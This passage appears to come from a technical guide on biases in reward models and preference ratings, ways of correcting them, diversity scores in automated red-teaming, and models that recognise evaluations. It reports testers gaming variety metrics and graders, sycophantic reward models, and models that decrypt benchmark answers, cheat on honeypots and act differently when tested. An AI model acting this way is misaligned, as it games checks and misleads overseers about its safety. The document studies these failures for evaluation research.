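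ΔL and ΔF are how much longer and more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and θ_L and θ_F are how strongly voters reward those differences. The analyst estimates s, θ_L and θ_F from many votes, then ranks the competitors by s alone to predict which would win if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose version A of the refund assistant beats version B in 55% of votes, a log-odds of 0.20. A's replies are two standard deviations longer and have two standard deviations more bold text. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, each extra standard deviation of length raised a reply's odds of winning by 8.3%, and each extra standard deviation of bold text raised them by 11.0%. These are 0.080 and 0.104 in log-odds. At those rates, style accounts for 2 × 0.080 + 2 × 0.104 = 0.37. Subtracting that from 0.20 leaves −0.17, so A would win 46% of votes if the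 two versions had the same style.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Chatbot Arena in which controlling for response length substantially reordered the models. It also cites evidence that such controls remove only part of the effect of length. One model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, ranged from 23% to 29% when only the instructions about response length changed.

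The calculation assumes that one coefficient fits every comparison. In the French data, extra length mattered far more among short answers than among long ones, so an average coefficient corrects some votes too much and others too little.

The correction also assumes that length has no value of its own. A ranking gives each model one fixed strength, so if a model wins more often on the questions where it writes more, the correction attributes those wins to length. If version A writes long replies mainly when a customer has three faulty items, and wins because it deals with all three, the correction would remove credit for real quality.

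*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that more votes can't show how much of raters' shared preference for long answers is bias. In any explanation of the votes, you can add an amount c to the true quality of every long answer and subtract c from every rater's bias towards length without changing the predicted votes. Votes can still show that one rater favours length more than another. The paper calls deciding how much of the shared preference is bias a normative choice, though it suggests that a few judgements from raters known to be unbiased could help.

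The estimate of length bias can change which answer wins a comparison. In a public dataset with 227 raters, Ferrara and colleagues put the bias at 0.99 in log-odds if every win by a much longer answer counts as bias, and at about 0.70 when they estimated it while training an 8-billion-parameter model. If a long reply wins 70% of its votes, correcting for the bias would lower its share to 46% with the larger estimate but only to 54% with the smaller one, so it would still win.

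### Correcting the reward model

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for each extra word from the reward. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared this with two other methods that need no retraining. One estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts that trend. The other, their own, finds the neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks or overlap with the question, and holds those neurons at their median values. For one reward model, FsfairX, the percentages of correct choices on a benchmark were:

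| Correction | Better answer has the fancier style | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neuron intervention | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The regression replaced a preference for elaborate answers with one for plain answers, and overall accuracy did not change. The neuron intervention avoided this trade-off on FsfairX largely because it had little effect. On a second reward model, it gained about two points on the plainer answers and lost half a point on the others.

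Developers can also train a reward model with two outputs, or heads, so that one tracks answer length and the other is independent of it, and then discard the length head. ODIN, a 2024 method of this kind, did well in its own tests at matched answer lengths. Lamparth and colleagues report that a later replication found no advantage over the uncorrected model, with 28% wins and 31% losses, although it did not match lengths. In the same replication, separating out length more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters preferred the longer answer. A variant that let the weight on length depend on the question did better, with 37% wins and 28% losses.

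Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used linear probes to correct length bias in reward models. They took a reward model's average internal activity on verbose correct answers, subtracted its average on concise correct ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model. An older reward model scored verbose answers too high. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, scored them so low that a short wrong answer sometimes beat a long correct one. The correction reduced both biases, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

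The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models endorsed the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less willing to agree with users who were right.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest of these results. Its method edits only the reward model's final layer and uses unlabelled answers from each new dataset to choose which features to correct. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three bias benchmarks. The 18-point gain was on comparisons where style conflicts with what people preferred, and it still left average accuracy there at 51%, about the same as a coin flip.

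Liu and colleagues also trained language models against the edited reward model. The average answer from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model but only to 285 with the edited one, which also led to slightly higher judged quality and about half as much sycophancy. A Llama model also became less verbose and less sycophantic, with no change in quality. These results are much better evidence than a benchmark score because they come from the model that users would get. But a single AI judge scored quality, and the main results do not cover factual accuracy or confidence, the two things that went wrong in the next experiment.

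### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning for 600 steps, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on TriviaQA's factual questions, which require free-form answers.

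| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty worked as intended, but the model was also wrong more often and slightly more confident on free answers. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both and called the penalty a success. A standard test of sycophancy showed no significant difference.

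Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the correction removes one way of earning reward and training pushes the model towards another. They think this happens because reward models favour confident wording, while hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" make answers longer. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models were much less likely to choose a correct answer when it opened with such a hedge.

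The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from lost accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused that loss. They used one small model and one reward model, and with only four runs at the heaviest penalty, the uncertainty range for accuracy is wide, 29% to 52%. The changes at the lighter penalty are hard to distinguish from noise.

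Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift with a different feature. When they applied a published length penalty at its original strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and 70% of them used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% after ordinary preference training.

### Why a fixed set of answers cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results of a correction by what happens to true quality and to the other unwanted features:

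| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers that the model scores or ranks. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a tester can't use any score computed from such a set to reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it.

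The proof needs only a simple case. Give each answer three numbers, for length, confidence and true quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction drops length from it. Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution in the base model's answers. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then shifts the average of each number by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Dropping length therefore has two effects:

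- average confidence changes by −Cov(length, confidence)/β
- average quality changes by −Cov(length, quality)/β

These covariances describe the base model's answers. The correction lowers quality by 0.5/β if the model's longer answers tend to be better (a covariance of 0.5), and raises it by the same amount if they tend to be worse (a covariance of −0.5). The audit answers don't come from the base model, so they and every score based on them are identical in both cases.

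The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease. Audit scores still have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. An audit score can therefore help a developer choose which corrections to try, but it can't show that a correction worked.

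This happened with real models when Lamparth and colleagues applied the length regression tested by Shinoda and colleagues to five reward models. Across all questions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same question, and among those the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When each reward model chose among 64 answers per question, the correction made the chosen answers worse for two of the five models and better for two. On school mathematics, one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

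They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference-based training and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the survey team's own retests. One of those two was the probe method that several of the same researchers had developed. Twelve reported that trained models improved but did not track enough other features, and the other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a trained model's quality. The published results therefore can't rule out substitution, though this doesn't mean that the 30 corrections failed.

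### Testing the trained model on several features

The remedy is to test the model that results from the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising the same base model with the original reward model and with the corrected one, by best-of-n or a short training run, then comparing the results on correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that this is enough to identify the result, provided the tester can measure true quality and tracks every unwanted feature that matters.

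That condition is hard to meet, and no list of features is complete. A developer can claim only that it found no substitution among the features it measured. The judge of quality should also use different criteria from the reward model, or it may make the same mistakes.

Three further checks are worth the effort:

- **Try weaker corrections.** If removing half of the length effect improves quality but removing all of it does not, the correction was too strong. If no strength helps, length was probably carrying real information.
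- **Compare the spread of rewards before and after.** Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. A corrected model might look better only because training changed it less.
- **Repeat the test on a second base model from a different family.** The same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.

The refund shop should train two assistants, one with a penalty for apologies and one without, and give both the same customer questions. It should count invented rules and apologies in the replies, and check whether the penalty has made the assistant more assertive or more willing to accept a customer's account of the policy. Best-of-n is a simpler first test because it needs no training.

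### Changing how people give ratings

A better rating procedure can keep some of these habits out of the data. The easiest change to justify is collecting each rater's judgement before showing them any model suggestions, because Schroeder and colleagues found that such suggestions strongly influence people's labels.

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) adopted this rule in *WhoSaidIt* at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators labelled what short texts revealed about their speakers. The annotators made their own judgements first, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the model disagreed. If the evidence remained unclear, the annotator's label stood. The model still had some influence, because the experts had used its summaries of earlier labels to write the guidelines. A developer that wants fully independent ratings also has to write the guidelines without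 the model's help.

Raters also need the means to check an answer. If the refund shop's raters could see the policy and the purchase date, they could check an answer in seconds instead of judging its tone. In the experiment with hurried people, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to them, which is a good reason to provide more thorough tests, though it does not show how much they would help. Extra time is not enough, since the lawyers took longer with rubrics than with direct comparisons but ended up further from the intended order.

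The shop can use items with known answers to measure length bias, which it cannot do from votes alone. If it writes two replies with the same correct content, one short and one padded, any consistent preference reflects the raters' shared taste for length. Suppose raters choose the padded reply in 60% of 300 independent judgements. The length bias is then about 0.41 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.12, and the shop can use that figure in its vote correction instead of guessing. It can also pair a short correct reply with a long wrong one to find raters who are not checking. The bias estimate holds only for similar questions, and only if the padding does not make the reply clearer.

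Instructions can change ratings a great deal. Gao and colleagues replaced broad guidelines with detailed ones and compared the old and new labels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For the speaker's gender, agreement was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. These figures exaggerate the effect on ordinary data because the researchers chose many disputed texts. They also concern labels rather than preferences, and they do not show that changing instructions regularly prevents habits from forming. A developer can test whether the question changes the ratings by giving random groups of raters different questions about the same replies, such as "Which is correct?" and "Which would you rather receive?" If the favoured reply depends on the question, a single preference score obscures a disagreement that the developer needs to resolve.

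Finally, the developer can measure what happens after the conversation. OpenAI blamed its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on too much attention to short-term feedback. That is a reason to look at later outcomes, but it doesn't prove that measuring them would have revealed the problem. The shop could randomly assign customers to two versions of the assistant and count how many contact the shop again about the same problem within two weeks. It would need about 3,200 customers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%. Fewer repeat contacts could also mean that customers gave up, so the shop should check a sample of cases against its policy. It should also keep the repeat-contact rate out of the reward, because an assistant trained to lower it could learn to discourage people from writing back.

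## Diversity criteria in red-teaming and how they are met on the surface

Raters reward wording that feels familiar, and testers tend to reuse attacks that have worked. If a team brings the refund shop a hundred failures, all involving an appliance that broke just after the refund period, the shop has learned about only one weakness.

Testers ask for varied prompts. Few teams can read thousands of them to judge their variety, so most rely on an automatic score. Testers can raise any of the usual scores without finding anything new.

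### How testers measure variety

The simplest diversity measures count shared words. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 minus Self-BLEU as its main diversity score to stay comparable with earlier work. Self-BLEU measures how many words the prompts have in common.

Other measures compare meanings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists u and v is

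cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction, and it is lower when the texts have less in common. Testers average it over all pairs of prompts. A low average similarity, or equivalently a high average distance (1 minus the similarity), indicates variety.

Testers can also make a grid, for example with topics as rows and styles as columns, and count how many cells contain at least one successful attack. This count ignores how evenly the attacks are spread. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures evenness with the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the categories' shares of the failures, the index is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). The shop's twelve original failures fell into families of six, four and two, so their index is 0.61, out of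 a maximum of 0.67 for three families.

### Nine requests to the refund assistant

A small example shows how these scores can mislead. We can define the word distance between two requests as the share of their distinct words that appear in only one of them. "My kettle broke after forty days. Please refund me" and the same request about a toaster together contain ten distinct words. Only "kettle" and "toaster" appear in just one request, so the distance is 0.2.

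Suppose the assistant gets all nine requests below wrong.

| Set | Requests | Average word distance | Products covered | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | "My kettle broke after forty days. Please refund me." The same for a toaster and for a lamp. | 0.20 | 3 | 1 |
| Reworded | "My kettle broke after forty days. Please refund me." "The toaster I bought six weeks ago has died. Can I have my money back?" "Hello, this lamp stopped working yesterday, six weeks after delivery. I want a refund." | 0.91 | 3 | 1 |
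| New situations | "My kettle broke after forty days. Please refund me." "My gift kettle broke after ten days. Please refund me." "My kettle broke after forty days. Staff promised to refund me." | 0.37 | 1 | 3 |

Rewording raises the score from 0.20 to 0.91, but the reworded requests still show only that the assistant ignores the thirty-day limit. The last set also shows that it invents a rule about gifts and accepts a promise it can't verify. If the shop filtered out any prompt that shared more than half its words with an earlier one, it would keep all the reworded requests and reject two of the three new situations. A grid with products as its rows would also rank the sets wrongly.

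Embeddings are better at recognising synonyms, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that variety in embeddings does not necessarily bring variety in the style of attack or the type of risk.

Grids are also limited because searching a fixed list of harms more thoroughly cannot reveal a harm that the list leaves out, as Gaikwad (2026) explains in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Gaikwad tested 75 harmful requests on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests and 35 to the 375 translated ones. The exact rate is unreliable because the test was small and used machine translation and a model as the judge. But a team whose grid had no row for language could have filled every cell and reported no failures.

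### What happens when variety is rewarded

Many teams now train a language model to do the testing. The tester writes a prompt, the tested model answers, and a grader decides whether the answer is a failure. If the tester is rewarded only for causing failures, reinforcement learning soon leads it to repeat one attack with small changes. Rewarding variety as well is meant to prevent this, but it also pushes the tester to raise its variety score in whatever way is easiest.

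The best-known early attempt was OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which split the work into two steps. First, a language model generated a long and varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no criterion for success. Then the researchers trained a tester to achieve those goals. The tester made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward when a new attempt differed from the earlier ones.

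To reward differences in style rather than subject, they removed the part of each embedding that the goals could explain and compared what was left. The style reward for a new attempt was 1 minus its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. They multiplied this by the reward for success, so the tester couldn't get a high reward by ignoring either style or success.

The tester still made its attacks count as more different by adding arbitrary text to them, so the researchers had to penalize length.

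They trained tester models the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo and ran each trained method three times. The averages from the jailbreak experiment are below. A higher variety score means more variety.

| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Style variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "Curiosity" reward for differing from earlier attacks | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
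| Several attempts, overall variety rewarded | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, style variety rewarded | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last two rows suggest that each tester improved mainly on the score it was rewarded for. Rewarding style raised style variety but not overall variety. The curiosity method, from earlier work, scored four times as high on overall variety as the success-only tester, but when the researchers read its attacks, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye".

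The goals had a similar problem. Both testers that made several attempts achieved their assigned goal only 3% of the time, although they usually got the model to say something harmful. Half of their success reward came from a general detector of harmful content, and they mostly optimised for that. A team that counted the goals on the list would have greatly overestimated what the testers had tried. The researchers did not see this problem in a separate experiment on prompt injection, where the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success.

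Beutel and colleagues also warned that a tester can succeed by exploiting a weakness in its grader instead of one in the tested model. Rewarding variety could make this harder to notice, because the tester would produce many false alarms that look different from one another.

### Testers that narrow as they improve

The problem remains in 2026. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained a tester and a defending model against each other. The tester became very effective but settled on a few ways of framing its requests. The researchers tried two ways to make its wording less predictable. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. They concluded that a reward for variety probably has to compare strategies instead of words.

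*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) reproduced the narrowing in three runs with open models. Each run had twelve rounds, with two tester updates and one defender update per round. The tester's reward depended only on success. After every update, the tester wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. Tava divided the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request by its value before training, so 0.75 means that the distance has fallen by a quarter.

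Variety ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from almost nothing to between 58% and 85%. In two runs, variety rose well above its starting level during the first few updates. It first fell below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates and stayed below it from about update 20 on. Attacks framed as fiction or as a hypothetical question grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

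Tava looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which compared three versions of the training with one run each.

| Share of the original variety | Defender trained too | Defender fixed | Defender trained too, tester learns at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 tester updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| After 24 tester updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
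| First update below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

Training the defender appeared to delay the narrowing by about six updates, and slowing the tester's learning delayed it by three more, but neither prevented it. The first delay is less certain than it looks in the table, because Tava's three earlier runs used the same set-up as the first column and fell below 0.75 at about the same point as the run with a fixed defender. The first two runs in the table also differed by 0.16 after two updates, when their settings were still identical. Slower learning also made the tester less successful, and at similar success rates it was no more varied than the tester in the first column.

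The most likely cause is the reward. From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. An attack that closely resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. Repeated training could amplify this modest advantage until similar attacks dominate. Tava did not test this by changing the reward, so it is still a hypothesis.

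The follow-up also shows that one diversity measure can reflect a tester's narrowing while another misses it. In the run with a trained defender, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request fell from 0.211 to 0.109 as the tester narrowed. By then, more than 80% of its training attacks opened with the same four words. Yet a score based on shared three-word phrases stayed between 98% and 104% of its starting value in all three runs. It was near its maximum from the start, because even similar attacks rarely share exact phrases.

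A grid could have been more misleading. In one earlier run, the mix of strategies became more even (the Gini-Simpson index rose from 0.60 to 0.72), while attacks that used the same strategy on the same request moved 38% closer together.

Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and the tester's attacks grew longer, so the embedding measure overstates the narrowing. Correcting for length raises the final figures in the table to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84. Tava used only one embedding model and did not have people label the strategies.

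Narrowing is not always this severe. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an April 2026 study from NVIDIA, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues gave the tester a specific goal and a suggested method of disguise in every prompt. Reinforcement learning raised the tester's average success rate on familiar kinds of goal from 34% to 85%, while its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Training therefore did little harm to variety when the instructions supplied much of it. The more successful trained testers also tended to produce more varied attacks.

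They then added a reward for differing from a stored set of the untrained model's attacks. In one set-up, this increased variety and raised success on unfamiliar goals but slightly lowered it on familiar ones. In another, which had been the best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the tester became nearly useless. Even where the score improved, the researchers saw nothing new when they read the attacks. Each result comes from a single run, so it's hard to say how often such a reward would help.

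### Human testers and assigned coverage

Testers also cluster on easy finds. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) note in *STAR* that open-ended instructions can cause this, because people drift towards weaknesses they already know or can exploit easily. Rewards for quick finds make it worse. If a company pays testers for each failure, for example, it makes sense for them to find one trick that works and reuse it. Hiring more testers is expensive and may not help, since they can all exploit the same weakness.

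STAR, a method from Google DeepMind, assigns coverage by giving each tester a generated instruction that specifies which rule to try to break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the instruction also specifies which demographic group to target. The tester chooses the topic. The researchers paid testers for their time rather than for what they found, and collected 8,360 conversations.

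The assignments covered the targeted groups fairly evenly, except where the researchers could not recruit enough matching testers. The researchers also found that the model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about some combinations of race and gender than about others, a difference that separate tests of race and gender would have missed.

Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with two open-ended red-teaming efforts, one by Anthropic and one at the DEFCON hacking conference. They sorted conversations from all three, along with real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable, into twenty clusters by their embeddings. They concluded that STAR gave more control over the subject without more clustering. Their counts support the claim about control better than the claim about clustering, because the three largest clusters contain 56% of STAR's conversations, compared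 with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEFCON's. STAR's largest clusters were at least on subjects the researchers had asked for, whereas the open-ended testers had drifted to theirs.

None of the three sets matched what users complained about. Conversations about advice and recommendations formed the largest cluster of flagged conversations, at 30%, but made up only about 1% of STAR's conversations and even less of the other two sets. Some of this gap may reflect differences in style, and STAR's testers couldn't upload documents as ordinary users can. Still, assigning testers what to cover works only as well as the list of assignments, so a team should compare that list with real complaints.

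Assignments also make the work harder. STAR used at most five parameters because people can keep only so many in mind. Some testers will meet an assignment only superficially. In the shop's case, a tester assigned to "gifts" could add the word "gift" to an old complaint about a late return.

### What to count, reward and sample

The most useful number is how many distinct causes of failure the testers have found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to this by counting unique confirmed vulnerabilities instead of prompts. It also checks whether each vulnerability recurs and has experts audit a sample for false alarms. The shop can group its failures by cause, as it would when deciding which families to repair and which to reserve.

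Grouping failures by cause takes skilled labour. At fifteen minutes each, 200 failures take fifty hours, and two people may disagree about what counts as one cause. Grouping a random sample takes less time and can also help the shop decide when to stop. If it groups 60 randomly chosen failures and finds three causes that appear only once, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is roughly 3 in 60, or 5%. This estimate covers only what the same testers would find by the same methods, so a low figure doesn't show that the search is complete and is a reason to change the method.

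If a team rewards an automated tester for variety, it should leave at least one other measure of variety out of the reward. For example, the team could reward embedding distance and have two people label the tactics in fifty randomly chosen successful attacks each month. If embedding distance rises but the number of tactics does not, the tester has learned to raise its score without broadening its tactics. This check requires labelling time and gives up whatever variety the tester would have gained from training on the better measure. As with any held-out check, the team should not use the reserved measure to choose between testers.

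Finally, the team should sample tests by the consequences of failure as well as by how much the prompts differ. Very different prompts can lead to the same trivial mistake, and a small change in wording can turn a harmless error into a dangerous one. *ASPIRE* sorts failures by consequence, such as stolen credentials or destroyed data, as well as by the method and location of the attack. The shop could set aside a quarter of its tests for each of four outcomes: an unauthorised refund, a refusal to pay a customer who is owed money, a leak of personal details, and advice to keep using a dangerous appliance.

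When a suite overrepresents dangerous appliances, its overall failure rate no longer describes ordinary use. Suppose the assistant fails 10% of the tests about dangerous appliances and 2% of the others. With equal numbers of each, the suite's overall failure rate is 6%. If only 1% of real conversations involve a dangerous appliance, customers see a failure rate of about 2.1%. To estimate that rate, the shop has to weight each group by its share of real traffic. It should also report the 10% separately so that the average doesn't hide it.

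## Models that recognise a test or its grader

A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the prompts are varied and the team has kept them secret from everyone who trains the model. It doesn't need to have seen the prompts before, because tests have features in common. In the refund shop's suite, every customer wants a refund they aren't owed and explains the problem in one tidy message, while real customers mostly ask where their parcel is.

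Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each of six groups of tests. Two of the six were private test sets, but the copies recognised them about as reliably as the public ones. The copies' reasoning suggested that they relied mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

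A model can also identify which test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the test's answers.

### Noticing a test, guessing its purpose and acting on the guess

A model can notice that it is in a test, guess what the test measures, and behave differently as a result. Researchers often call all of this evaluation awareness, but a model can take one of these steps without taking the next. The refund assistant might notice that an order number is fake and still reply exactly as it would to a customer. Or it might decide that the testers are checking for warmth and promise a refund it would have denied a real customer, in which case recognising the test makes it look worse than it is.

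Suppose the assistant recognises a share q of the test prompts. It invents a rule at rate m₁ when it recognises a test and at rate m₀ when it doesn't. The suite then measures

q m₁ + (1 − q) m₀

while customers, whom the assistant rarely mistakes for testers, experience a rate close to m₀. If q is 40% and the suite shows a 2% failure rate, the rate for customers depends on what recognition does:

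| Behaviour in recognised tests | m₁ | Rate for customers (m₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Never invents a rule | 0% | 3.3% |
| Behaves as usual | 2% | 2.0% |
| Misjudges what the testers want | 4% | 0.7% |

So an evaluator can't work out from the share of tests a model recognises how wrong the score is, or even whether it is too high or too low. The calculation also assumes that recognised and unrecognised prompts are otherwise equally tempting, which is often untrue. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the clear cases of that model remarking on a test came mainly from scenarios that hinted at testing or were very extreme, such as one in which a misaligned AI had supposedly stolen the model.

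### OpenAI's comparison of evaluation and production

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models, working as agents on long tasks, behaved in safety evaluations and in production, meaning real use. It examines how they responded to warnings, restrictions and other obstacles that might matter for safety. The researchers matched each evaluation with production decisions that tested a comparable distinction.

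All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave well only when someone is checking. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the evaluation's purpose incorrectly.

The researchers then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultant's article about the study, gives figures for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, and 18% when told that the same test checked whether it resisted prompt injection. The rate probably fell because a model trying to resist prompt injection tends to reject instructions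 it comes across while working, and a genuine warning can look like one of those.

The experiment is strong evidence that a model's idea of the objective can change its score, but weaker evidence that mistaken ideas cause the whole gap. Naming the right objective also instructs the model, so the 92% may be higher than it would achieve in production. The "comparable" production decisions may also be easier, for example because real warnings are clearer than invented ones. A gap in this direction is little reassurance either, because a model that learns to infer the objective correctly could start to look safer in tests than it is.

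### One added line and Claude Fable 5.2

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes a small experiment using a honeypot in which models often take an illegitimate shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs with the original prompt, and in 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

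This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that announcing an evaluation changes little. But the added line also includes the information that the benchmark measures behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective. Both results fit the idea that models respond more to a test's apparent purpose than to the fact that it is a test. The results come from different models on different tasks, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

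The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single honeypot. Its author calls the result very tentative and later softened the post's title. The author also chose the added line because it had been the most revealing change in earlier work. Adding a hint shows only what a model does with the hint, and a model that needs one may not work out the purpose of an ordinary test.

Other observations in the post make the result more worrying. On a benchmark of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. The author then gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with accidental, exploitable flaws, and it cheated, partly by tailoring its program to the evaluation data. The author's impression was that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, much of its lead on the benchmark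 comes from recognising traps. One control task isn't enough to establish that, but any team with a honeypot suite can run the same check by adding a few ordinary tasks with accidental flaws.

### What the 43% figure measures

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the Mythos 5.2 system card describes the same model as the experiment above. The card reports that awareness of the test appeared to shape what the model did in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

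The critic cheema (2026) quotes the card's method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which give partial readings of a model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

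One of cheema's objections is that the card's wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness was. The more important one is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct the audit's other scores. Awareness could have led the model to resist a temptation it would otherwise have given in to, or to take a fictional emergency less seriously.

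The judge infers a connection from one transcript, so the figure is also not a causal measurement, even though "shape" sounds causal. To measure an effect, Anthropic would have to run the same scenario with the awareness removed and compare the model's choices. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary customers either, because audit scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Counting what models write about tests is easier but less reliable. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent refusals and a new way of phrasing them. The internal readings suggested that Mythos Preview considered whether it was in a test, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts. This figure uses a looser definition than the 43% figure, so the two do not show a trend.

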